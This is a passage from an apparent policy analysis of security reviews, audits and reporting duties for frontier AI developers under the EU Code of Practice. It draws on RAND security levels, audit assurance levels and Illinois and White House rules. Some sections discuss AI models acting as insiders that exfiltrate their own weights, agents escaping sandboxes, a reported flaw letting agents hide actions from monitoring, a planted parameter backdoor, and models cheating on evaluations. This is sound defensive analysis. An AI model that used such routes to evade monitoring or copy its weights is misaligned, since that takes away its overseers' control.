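| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | SL3 | Elite external red team, ongoing penetration tests |
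| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level attackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, help from a state | SL4 | Attempts to extract the weights, integrity tests of employees |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | Searches for flaws that nobody has yet discovered |

Apart from the currency, the main difference between the two documents is how they treat insiders. RAND includes them in OC3 because stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping a crime syndicate. The Code treats insider threats separately and defines them more broadly, to include senior management, AI models and accidental leaks. RAND's 2024 levels cover only theft and copying, whereas the Code also covers sabotage. A provider that has reached SL3 has therefore dealt with only part of what the Code requires.

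RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces RAND's earlier definitions of attackers unchanged and renames the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from new levels for protecting research techniques. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns the third level into 262 specific controls, which RAND expects companies to be able to introduce within 6 to 12 months.

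But ten people with €1 million can do more today than they could in 2024. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources increasingly powerful. Mythos Preview, for example, has already completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Reviewers should therefore assume that the ten attackers have the best AI model they could realistically get, possibly a jailbroken version of the provider's own.

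#### States as attackers

A provider whose model is among the best at cyberattacks should expect foreign states to want it, so a Security Goal that covers only criminals and insiders would be hard to justify. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

The level of protection needed against state attackers is uncertain. RAND based its security levels on the judgment of experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024. Others have since begun to develop it into a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

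A provider that can't stop such a state from stealing the weights should say so in its Security Goal. It should then account for the remaining chance of theft when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

#### A stricter rule on outside reviews

RAND's benchmarks require external reviews from SL2 upwards, while the Code requires them only if internal expertise is inadequate. RAND offers the benchmarks as information, not as a compliance standard. But signatories must describe in the Model Report how far their security matches relevant standards or guidance, and the Code names RAND's report as an example. A provider that claimed to have reached SL3 without external reviews would therefore need to explain why it had not met that part of the benchmarks.

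### Appendices 4.1 to 4.4 in practice

A provider may replace the measures listed in Appendix 4 with others that achieve the same objectives, so a reviewer who only checks for the listed measures may misjudge whether the provider meets those objectives. The reviewer needs evidence of which measures the provider has put in place, and practical tests of whether they withstand attacks. For many of these tests, the provider can create a dummy file of random numbers, as large as the real weights and protected in the same way, which testers can steal without doing harm.

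#### The network

Appendix 4.1 is meant to keep intruders off the network and to reduce the risk from fraudulent emails, infected devices and known software flaws. Its measures include multi-factor authentication, email filters and regular updates. It also calls for 802.1x, a standard that makes devices prove their identity before they can join the network, and for zero trust architecture, in which being inside the network isn't enough to get access.

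The reviewer should ask for the actual settings as well as the written policy, and look for exceptions, such as an old account that needs only a password or a server that has missed six months of updates. A practical test can reveal exceptions the company doesn't know about. A tester might connect an unregistered laptop in a meeting room, or leave a charging cable on somebody's desk. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, so a policy that bans only memory sticks isn't enough.

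#### Copies and encryption

Appendix 4.2 requires encryption, restricted entry to data centres, a registry of every place that holds unreleased weights, and alerts when anyone copies them to an unmanaged device. The reviewer compares the registry with her own search of the company's storage, which is made easier by the large size of the files. The search may turn up copies in unexpected places, such as researchers' laptops. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still stored there, but expected companies to confine them increasingly to data centres.

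Under the Code, model weights should be encrypted with at least 256-bit security. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, too many to try, so an attacker is more likely to steal the key or copy the weights while the model is running, when ordinary computers hold them unencrypted in memory. The reviewer should therefore find out who can use the keys and whether an administrator can read the memory.

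Confidential computing would help with the second problem by using secure enclaves to protect the weights while the model runs. The Code requires it "as appropriate". RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed it was the right next step, though RAND didn't consider it ready for commercial use in mid-2024. The reviewer should ask which machines use it now.

A practical test is to copy a dummy file to an unmanaged laptop and record whether an alert goes off and how long somebody takes to respond.

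#### Interfaces to the weights

Researchers and software need to use the weights but rarely need to read the whole file. Appendix 4.3 requires providers to authorise each person and program with access, check these permissions at least every six months, and review the software for vulnerabilities. Providers must also limit how many people can reach the weights without using a hardened interface, which is software designed to make copying difficult.

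The number of people with direct access to the weights strongly affects the risk of theft. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance each year of bribing, blackmailing or hacking any given person with this access. If 500 people have it, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. With 30 people, it is about 3%. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. The disagreement matters less with better interfaces, which let more people work with the weights without being able to copy them.

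Limits on output can also slow a thief down. If the weights take up two terabytes and the system can send out only 4 megabytes a second, copying them takes 2 × 10¹² / (4 × 10⁶) = 500,000 seconds, or almost six days. Copying them at one gigabyte a second takes about 33 minutes. But a service that sends its customers a million tokens a second, at roughly four bytes each, already needs 4 megabytes a second. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

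The reviewer asks for a list of the people and programs authorised to access the weights, why each needs access, and when each was last checked. A tester with a researcher's account then tries to extract a dummy file through the approved software, for instance by requesting it in thousands of small pieces.

#### Employees

Appendix 4.4 requires background checks on employees and contractors who have or could get access to unreleased weights, and training in how to recognise and report insider threats. The reviewer compares the list of people who have access with the list of people the company has checked, and contractors are the most likely to be missing from the second list.

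A background check reveals little about an employee who runs into debt two years after joining, so the reviewer also needs to know what any one person, including the chief executive, can do alone. To test this, a cooperating executive could ask an engineer to send a dummy file to a private address "for an urgent board meeting". If the engineer complies, the company's rule that exports need two approvals offers little protection.

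#### The model as an insider

The Code also counts the model itself as a possible insider. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on AI and personnel security, argues that conventional cybersecurity can't solve the problem of AI insiders. The problem is hard partly because an agent may hold valid permissions, so its first harmful action can look like ordinary work.

Human and AI insiders can also work together. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that a malicious employee could hijack a well-behaved model and get it to send its weights to a foreign government.

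The measure listed in the Code is to run models in sandboxes. A reviewer should ask for every permission that the company's internal agents hold, including any they inherit from the employees who start them. Testers can then instruct an agent to move the dummy file to an outside server that the testers control, using the same containment as in a cyber evaluation. If the agent fails to move the file, that is only weak evidence that the protections work, because the agent may not have tried as hard as it could.

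Appendix 4.4 lists only one measure against sabotage, which is to check the training data for signs of tampering. This wouldn't catch someone who altered the finished weights. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signatures, which show whether a file still matches the original. A tester can check that the signatures work by changing one number in a test copy of the weights and seeing whether the company's software still loads the copy.

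### The other checks in Appendix 4.5

Appendix 4.5 also lists checks that apply even to a provider with plenty of internal expertise.

The Code requires frequent red-teaming of the company but doesn't specify who should do it or how long it should last. A red team of five people working for eight weeks puts in about nine person-months, compared with 40 for ten attackers working for four months. The provider can make up some of the difference by giving the team information and access that real attackers would need months to get. For SL3, RAND recommends an elite external team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and permission to test insider threats.

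Bug bounties may reveal ways into the network through public-facing systems, but they reveal little about the route from there to the weights. Reports that outsiders send through the provider's secure channel can be just as useful. In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling companies who had exploited a flaw to use its models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and reported that nobody had taken any weights.

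**Personnel integrity testing** checks whether employees resist pressure and report it. A tester might pose as a recruiter and offer an engineer money for a harmless-looking internal document. RAND lists occasional tests only from SL4, so the Code is stricter here than RAND's SL3. The tests can damage trust, and employment law may restrict them. It would be sensible to agree the rules with staff representatives, and to measure reporting rates rather than punish employees who don't report the approach.

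**Intrusion detection** software looks for suspicious activity on devices and networks. The Code requires it on all of them, along with a security team to respond. A reviewer should check for gaps in coverage and compare the response time with the time it takes to copy the weights. A response within a day may be fast enough if copying takes six days, but if it takes 33 minutes, the system has to block the transfer automatically.

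Monitoring can be incomplete even at a leading company. Anthropic's offline monitoring didn't yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, according to a reading of the company's August 2026 Risk Report on the blog ai.rud.is (2026).

### From a Security Goal to a review plan

Suppose a provider's Security Goal is to protect its model weights from ten professional criminals with several months and €1 million, from any employee or executive acting alone, and from its own models. The provider hires an outside firm to check whether it meets this goal.

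The reviewers start by setting the scope. RAND lists five environments that may need protection: training, research, internal use, the public service, and copies that other organisations run on their own premises. The company has proposed reviewing training and the public service. The reviewers add research and internal use, because both have access to the full weights. The fifth environment does not apply, because no other organisation has a copy on its premises.

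| Attacker | Evidence | Practical test |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Network settings, update records, registry of copies, list of exceptions | Five testers attack for eight weeks. After two weeks they receive an ordinary employee's account. |
| Employee or executive | Access lists, background checks, six months of export approvals | A cooperating engineer and a cooperating executive each try to remove the dummy file. |
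| Internal model | Agents' permissions, sandbox settings, monitoring records | Agents try to send the dummy file to the testers' server. |

In the first two weeks, the testers don't get in. Once they have the employee's account, they find a password in an old script. It opens a research server that holds a backup of the dummy file, and this backup isn't in the registry. They start copying it on a Friday evening. The detection software raises an alert within an hour, but nobody reads it until Monday, when the copy is complete. The executive's request fails because an engineer insists on a second approval. The agents don't get out of their sandboxes.

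Together, the old password, the missing registry entry and the unread alert gave the testers a route to the weights that was well within the means of the criminals in the Security Goal. The reviewers should therefore conclude that the provider doesn't meet its goal, even though an ordinary security report might rate each of these problems as medium.

Deleting the backup would close this route but not explain why it was missing from the registry. The provider also has to find out how the backup came about, search for others, and have somebody on duty at weekends. Two months later the testers return. They try the old route, then look for a new one, with the dummy file in a different place. If they fail, the reviewers can report that five testers with an employee's account found no route in the time they had, but not that the weights are safe.

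The provider should repeat the review after major changes, such as opening a new data centre. It should also reconsider the Security Goal before it trains a much more capable model, because that model may attract stronger attackers.

### What certificates show

Companies often answer questions about their security with a certificate or an auditor's report. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, a company decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks, chooses controls and has an auditor check that its security management works as the standard requires. SOC 2 is a report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers how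 well they worked over a period of months.

Both are useful evidence of basic security practices, such as closing the accounts of people who leave the company. But neither shows that the weights are safe from a given attacker. A company can leave its research cluster out of the audit's scope, and the auditor mostly examines records rather than spending months trying to break in. Neither standard specifies an attacker such as the Code's ten professionals.

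RAND noticed a similar problem with general security frameworks, which increasingly let organisations define their own requirements. This makes the frameworks flexible, but organisations can reach very different conclusions about what good security requires. Two companies with the same certificate might therefore offer very different protection, and one of them might not stop even a skilled hacker working alone.

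RAND's 262 controls for SL3 would be a better basis for a certificate. RAND adapted them from NIST's general catalogue, but chose them to stop organised criminals and insiders. An auditor could check them one by one. A practical test would still be necessary, because a company could meet 261 of the controls and lose its weights through a failure in the remaining one.

### What developers have disclosed

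When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said in its own report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), that it had introduced stronger protection against theft of its weights. Its February 2026 Risk Report has about two pages on the security of its weights, including notable controls, and the company completely redacted one of the report's appendices.

METR has reviewed some of Anthropic's risk assessments, but not on weight security. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the unredacted report, commented on what Anthropic had removed from the public version, and found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. METR was more critical in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, finding that the section didn't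 adequately support its conclusion. So Anthropic allows reviewers to publish unwelcome findings, which would make an outside review of its weight security more credible.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, can request an external review of the company's risk reports. It had not requested one for the August 2026 report, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

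OpenAI has allowed a review that comes closer to a security review in the Code's sense. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, as Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them on site.

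METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also identified a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

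OpenAI received the full 61-page report. The public received a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose the redactions. They expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

The review is relevant to the insider threats covered by the Code because a model that can avoid monitoring has a better chance of copying its own weights. But the review didn't test whether criminals or employees could steal the weights, and neither did METR's two reviews at Anthropic.

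### Secrecy and verification

Providers have good reason to keep security reviews confidential, since the findings could help someone steal the weights. Even the details of a fixed vulnerability can be worth withholding if they reveal how the remaining defences work.

A provider could withhold some details of a review and still publish the reviewer's name, the dates, the attacker defined in the Security Goal, the testers' effort and starting access, whether they reached the dummy file, and whether a retest confirmed the fixes. Customers and researchers would learn much more from these facts than from a statement that the provider takes security seriously. A thief would learn very little from reading, for example, that five testers with an employee's account found one route to the file in eight weeks and could no longer use it when they retested two months later.

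Embarrassment may be a bigger obstacle. A company that publishes a failed test will get worse headlines than a competitor that never ran one. Publishing only after a successful retest would reduce both the embarrassment and the danger, but unless the company commits to a deadline beforehand, it could postpone the retest indefinitely.

Readers still couldn't check the result, so they would have to rely on the reviewer. Reviewers should therefore be free to say whether the provider removed anything that affects their conclusions. Such a statement would reveal nothing about where the weights are or who guards them, and OpenAI has already accepted a similar term in its agreement with Apollo.

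## Audits of a developer's whole practice

An auditor compares a developer's conduct with the company's own safety framework or with the law, using records, interviews and repeats of some tests. Suppose the framework promises that the company won't release a model until outside experts have tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks and the head of safety has approved the results. A tester can measure that ability, while an auditor checks whether the experts finished before the release date and whether the head of safety read their report or only a summary.

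Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a full system for such audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. In their definition, a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Several of them work for organisations that test AI, which would benefit from more demand for audits.

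### Why the whole company

An auditor can be right about everything she examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one:

- The auditor examines the flagship model, but the company also runs a riskier version for one customer or for its own researchers.
- The company changes the system after the audit, for example by adding a tool or loosening a filter.
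- Each part is safe alone but the combination isn't. A model may refuse a harmful task in one conversation and still complete it in pieces across several.
- The public service is well protected, but the training servers behind it are not.

They therefore want auditors to look at the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Governance includes who makes decisions and whether staff feel pressure to cut corners.

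Hardware matters in an audit because a company can't train a large model without it. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, and its records account for 92% of their time over a year. The other 8% is equivalent to 8,000 chips running all year. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, they could carry out about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 25 times the threshold at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The chips may have been idle or broken, but the auditor has to ask what happened. Such accounting is technically difficult, so in less thorough audits she would probably have to trust the company's figures.

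### The steps of an audit

The auditor starts with **criteria**, the statements she will check the company against. They can come from law, industry standards or the company's own promises. A criterion is useful only if a company could fail it, as it could with "Two people must approve every export of model weights" but not with "We take security seriously."

The auditor and the company then agree in a contract on the audit's **scope**, meaning the systems, risks and period it covers. The report should explain any exclusions. The auditor needs some freedom to widen the scope later, because the records may reveal an unexpected problem. Where possible, she also writes down her questions and pass marks before seeing any results, so that she can't adjust them afterwards.

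Auditors gather evidence from several sources because any one of them can be misleading. If the minutes show that a safety committee approved a release, auditors can ask each member separately what the committee discussed. Auditors can also repeat some of the company's tests to see whether they get the same scores, and check that the model the company tested is the one it sells.

An auditor usually has time to examine only a sample. Suppose a developer updated its models 60 times in a year and skipped a required safety check for six of those updates. If the auditor examines ten updates at random, the chance of seeing none of the six is 54/60 × 53/59 × … × 45/51, or about 32%. With 25 updates, it falls to about 3%. But if the developer skipped the check only once, an auditor who examines 25 updates still has a 58% chance of missing it. Sampling also fails if the developer leaves an update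 off the list from which the sample is drawn, so the auditor should compare that list with a separate record, such as the log of software changes.

If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. The company should be able to correct factual errors in the draft and respond to it. The auditor should record the company's objections, and an arbitrator should settle disputes that would otherwise hold up the audit.

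In the conclusion, the auditor states whether the company met the criteria, her reasons, and any reservations. She also states the **level of assurance**, meaning how confident readers can be in the conclusion. The company's board should get the full report. The public can get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

**Follow-up** includes checking that the company has fixed the problems and that the audit's conclusion still holds. A yearly or half-yearly review may be enough for governance, which changes slowly. A release or serious incident should trigger a separate review, and software can monitor settings that change daily. The conclusion should lapse when something important changes, but auditors don't yet agree on how large a change has to be.

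### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how far readers can trust an audit. Access is only one part of that, so the AALs differ from the access levels, AL1 to AL3, that Charnock and colleagues proposed for model evaluations.

| Level | Access | What auditors examine | What they could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
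| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, its reasoning text and output scores, filters on or off, some internal documents | One system and the decisions about it | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate: at least several months | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, decision records, staff in several departments | One or more systems and the company's wider practices | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
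| AAL-3, high: several years | All models and training data, any process or decision, internal messages about safety | All the company's activities, with major decisions reviewed as they happen | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring or hardware, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident records of all infrastructure, inspections at short notice | Everything, by several independent teams, including hardware | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat |

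AAL-1 and AAL-2 differ most in how much the auditor relies on what the company tells her. After an AAL-1 audit, she might report that in three weeks she found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. After an AAL-2 audit, she could report that she had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Neither level is designed to catch a company that lies skilfully.

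AAL-3 is meant to catch most lies. For AAL-4, auditors assume that the company has plenty of money and will take every chance to cheat. They might take apart some of its chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing power. Such an audit would be excessive for most purposes, but two rival governments might want one to confirm that each is keeping an agreement on AI.

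In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level of current practice. They counted an early METR review of Anthropic's sabotage risk assessment among the first audits at that level. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments soon.

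Access has improved since then. METR's team at Anthropic can use internal tools and talk to staff, much as AAL-2 requires. METR and Redwood Research also read internal code and documentation when they examined OpenAI's monitoring. These are the best outside assessments so far, and they have some of the depth of an AAL-2 audit. But each covered a narrow subject, such as how much AI speeds up research, and none assessed the company's practices as a whole, as an AAL-2 audit would.

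### Objections to audits

#### Unsettled criteria

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no sufficiently detailed, generally accepted criteria for frontier AI audits. Existing laws mostly require a company to have a safety policy but set few standards for its content. Detailed standards could take years to write, while models change within months. A company may also learn to meet the wording of the standards without becoming safer.

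Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that providers decide what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. An auditor could then see, for example, that one company stopped testing after two weeks without findings while another continued for eight. This would help the auditor compare companies, but judging two weeks too short would still require a standard.

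Vague criteria are a good reason to distrust a general verdict that a company is "safe". They matter less when an auditor checks specific promises, because the auditor doesn't need a theory of safety to establish that a company skipped a promised test.

#### Too few auditors

A company audit requires expertise in AI evaluation, computer security and corporate governance, and few organisations have all three. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists for parts of the work and take responsibility for the result. They also want to train academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills.

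Fear of lawsuits could make the shortage worse. If a critical report lowered a developer's share price, the developer might sue the auditor, which may have only a tiny fraction of the developer's money. Auditors could then avoid the riskiest companies. Legal protection for work done in good faith would help, but it shouldn't be so broad that nobody is liable when a careless audit contributes to an accident.

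#### Cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Even $1 million is only about 1.3% of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4, so the fee is a poor reason for a leading developer to avoid an audit. Staff time and possible release delays may cost it more than the fee. The fee would be a much greater burden for a small provider, which is a reason to match the audit level to the risk.

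#### False reassurance

People may take "audited" to mean "safe". Financial auditors have long had this problem. The public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, but auditors claim much less. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 over money that didn't exist, although its auditors had approved its accounts for years.

An AAL-1 audit is especially easy to oversell, since some other industries wouldn't call it an audit. Stating the level helps only if readers know what it means, so the auditor should list the main things she couldn't detect next to her conclusion. She should also be able to object if the company leaves these limits out of its advertising. Even so, a limited audit can do harm if a government or customer accepts it in place of a more thorough one.

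### External assurance under Measure 8.1

The Code has no general requirement for a company audit. The closest provision is Measure 8.1, which requires signatories to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Assurance means telling the board, or a similar independent body, whether the company's ways of assessing and reducing risk are adequate. The Code calls for internal and, "as appropriate", external assurance.

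In October 2026, the EU Publications Office published a legal analysis of Commitment 8, which contains this measure, with the European Commission listed as the author. The analysis concentrates on Measure 8.1, where the need for clarification is greatest. It includes a detailed checklist and compares the measure with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It uses the method of interpretation already applied to the rule on outside security reviews.

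Under this method, "as appropriate" probably creates a duty to consider external assurance, but no general duty to obtain it. The phrase's ordinary meaning allows for cases where external assurance isn't appropriate. The surrounding provisions support this reading, because the drafters made outside model evaluation the default and listed the exemptions, but did neither for external assurance.

The purpose and proportionality limit the provider's freedom. A small company with one model might reasonably rely on internal checks. A developer of one of the most capable models would find that harder to defend, especially if its internal auditors report to the executives whose work they check. Such a developer also couldn't easily substitute an outside model evaluation, because testing the model doesn't show whether the company's procedures work. The provider must describe in its safety framework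 how it has allocated the four responsibilities, so the AI Office can see whom the provider relies on.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function (2025)* argues for using internal auditors to fulfil Commitment 8, because they can examine models, systems and governance, and keep up with changes throughout the year. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal auditors independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. Both positions are reasonable, since the measure is mainly meant to inform the board, which can learn a lot from its own auditors even though customers and regulators have less reason to trust them.

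### Requirements elsewhere

| Rule | Who | Checked by | Against what | How often | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Code, Measure 8.1 | Signatories that provide models with systemic risk | Internal and, as appropriate, external assurance providers | Adequacy of the provider's risk management | No fixed interval | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before | An independent third party | The developer's own framework | Every year | 2028 |
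| White House accord | Six companies that signed | An external auditor or evaluator | The company's internal controls | No fixed interval | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 |
| UK code on AI cyber security | Developers and operators of AI systems, voluntarily | Independent security testers, as a recommendation | Security of the system | Before release and after major updates | January 2025 |

#### Illinois and California

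Illinois was the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit requirement starts a year later. It applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

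The auditor must assess whether the developer follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* adds that the bill called for public summaries of the audits and redacted versions for regulators.

An audit against a company's own framework is only as strict as that framework. Illinois limits this problem by requiring the framework to address certain topics, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the company's internal use of its models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. However, a framework can address every required topic and still set a low standard.

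Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that developers run a trial audit to find problems before the law starts requiring audits in 2028. A trial could also reveal which promises are too vague to check. The sensible response would be to clarify those promises, though a company might be tempted to delete them.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that California's existing frontier law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act don't require independent audits of developers' compliance. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification was voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state from 2027 and let the public report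 misconduct by them. Neither version required yearly audits of developers, and a developer could have avoided audits under SB 813 by giving up the legal defence.

#### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. A company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

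This is a sound structure, but it creates no legal duty. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and the companies will develop standards together. One signatory could hire a firm for a full audit while another asks an evaluator to run a few tests. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair. In the United States, an oversight board sets standards for the financial auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, which could have a second team repeat an audit to check whether both teams reach the same conclusion.

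On 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. An auditor hired in December will start work before the standards are due, and may have to help choose the criteria it later applies.

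#### The UK's code on AI cyber security

The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers the security of AI systems in general, including those of companies far too small for the Illinois law. It distinguishes between what organisations "shall" do and what they "should" do. Developers "shall" test every system as part of a security assessment before releasing it. They "should" use independent testers with relevant technical skills and test a major update as if it were a new model.

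The code calls for many of the records an auditor needs, though it doesn't call for an audit of the company. It requires developers to keep an audit trail of a system's design, including its models, datasets and prompts. It also recommends that they log changes to the standing instructions that govern how a model behaves. An auditor can later use that log to check whether a model that passed a test in March had the same instructions when customers used it in April.

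## How findings reach the regulator and the public

Outside evaluators report their findings to the provider, which decides what to do about them. The AI Office reads about them in the provider's Model Report, normally by the day of release, and the public gets a summary at most.

### From a finding to a decision

Suppose a provider is about to release a model that can break into a small company's network on its own. The provider's safety framework, which explains how it manages systemic risks, requires safeguards on such a model to withstand at least 100 hours of attack by experts. The provider's own team has spent 150 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but an outside evaluator finds one after 40 hours.

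The safeguards have failed the provider's own test. Under Measure 4.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory may proceed only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess the risks again. The provider postpones the launch and adds a filter. The evaluator then attacks the model for another 120 hours without success.

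The provider must also leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests and the chance that attackers will get around its safeguards. Twenty hours above the minimum is a thin margin, especially since the evaluator has already beaten the internal team once. A cautious provider would bring in a second evaluator, but this provider decides the margin is wide enough and releases the model on Monday, 11 January 2027.

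### What the Model Report contains

Measure 7.2 requires the provider to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and to name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The provider must also describe how it decided to proceed, including whether and how outside evaluators' input informed the decision. In the example, the provider would have to explain that outsiders broke its safeguards and that it added a filter as a result.

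Measure 7.3 requires the provider to report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and describe the access and resources that evaluators had. Scoring can change a result a lot. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals in tests of its abilities as successes, assuming that the model could have done the tasks. Counting refusals as failures could make a model appear much less capable from the same transcripts.

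The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show what a test looked like but too few to check for rare problems. If the model cheated in 10% of its runs, five random samples would miss the cheating about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the provider must include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, even if it was not among the random samples.

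Measure 7.4 requires the provider to supply any available reports from its external evaluators and security reviewers, and to explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used no external evaluators, it must show which exemption applied. Supplying a report doesn't imply that the provider agrees with it, and the evaluators keep control over its publication.

The provider only has to supply reports that are "available", and only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. If an evaluator gave its findings in a meeting, or signed a strict confidentiality agreement, the AI Office might get only the provider's account. Evaluators can avoid this by insisting on a written report and on the right to send it to the Office.

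#### The deadline

The provider must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The provider can't redact this version unless national security laws require it to. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but must send an interim report without delay.

The interim report has to contain the reasoning under Measure 7.2, but not the evidence or the outsiders' reports. In the example, the AI Office could learn on 11 January that the provider considers the evaluator's finding resolved, but not receive the evaluator's report until 1 February, when customers would have been using the model for three weeks. The Code doesn't require the Office to approve the report before the release.

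#### The public version

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the Model Report "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must give a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the protective measures. Signatories can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken those measures if published. They don't have to publish a summary for a similarly safe or safer model.

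The measure doesn't require the summary to describe individual outside findings. The provider in the example could write that "internal and external experts tested the safeguards extensively" and leave out the jailbreak that took 40 hours. Readers would probably learn about the jailbreak only if the evaluator published its own account.

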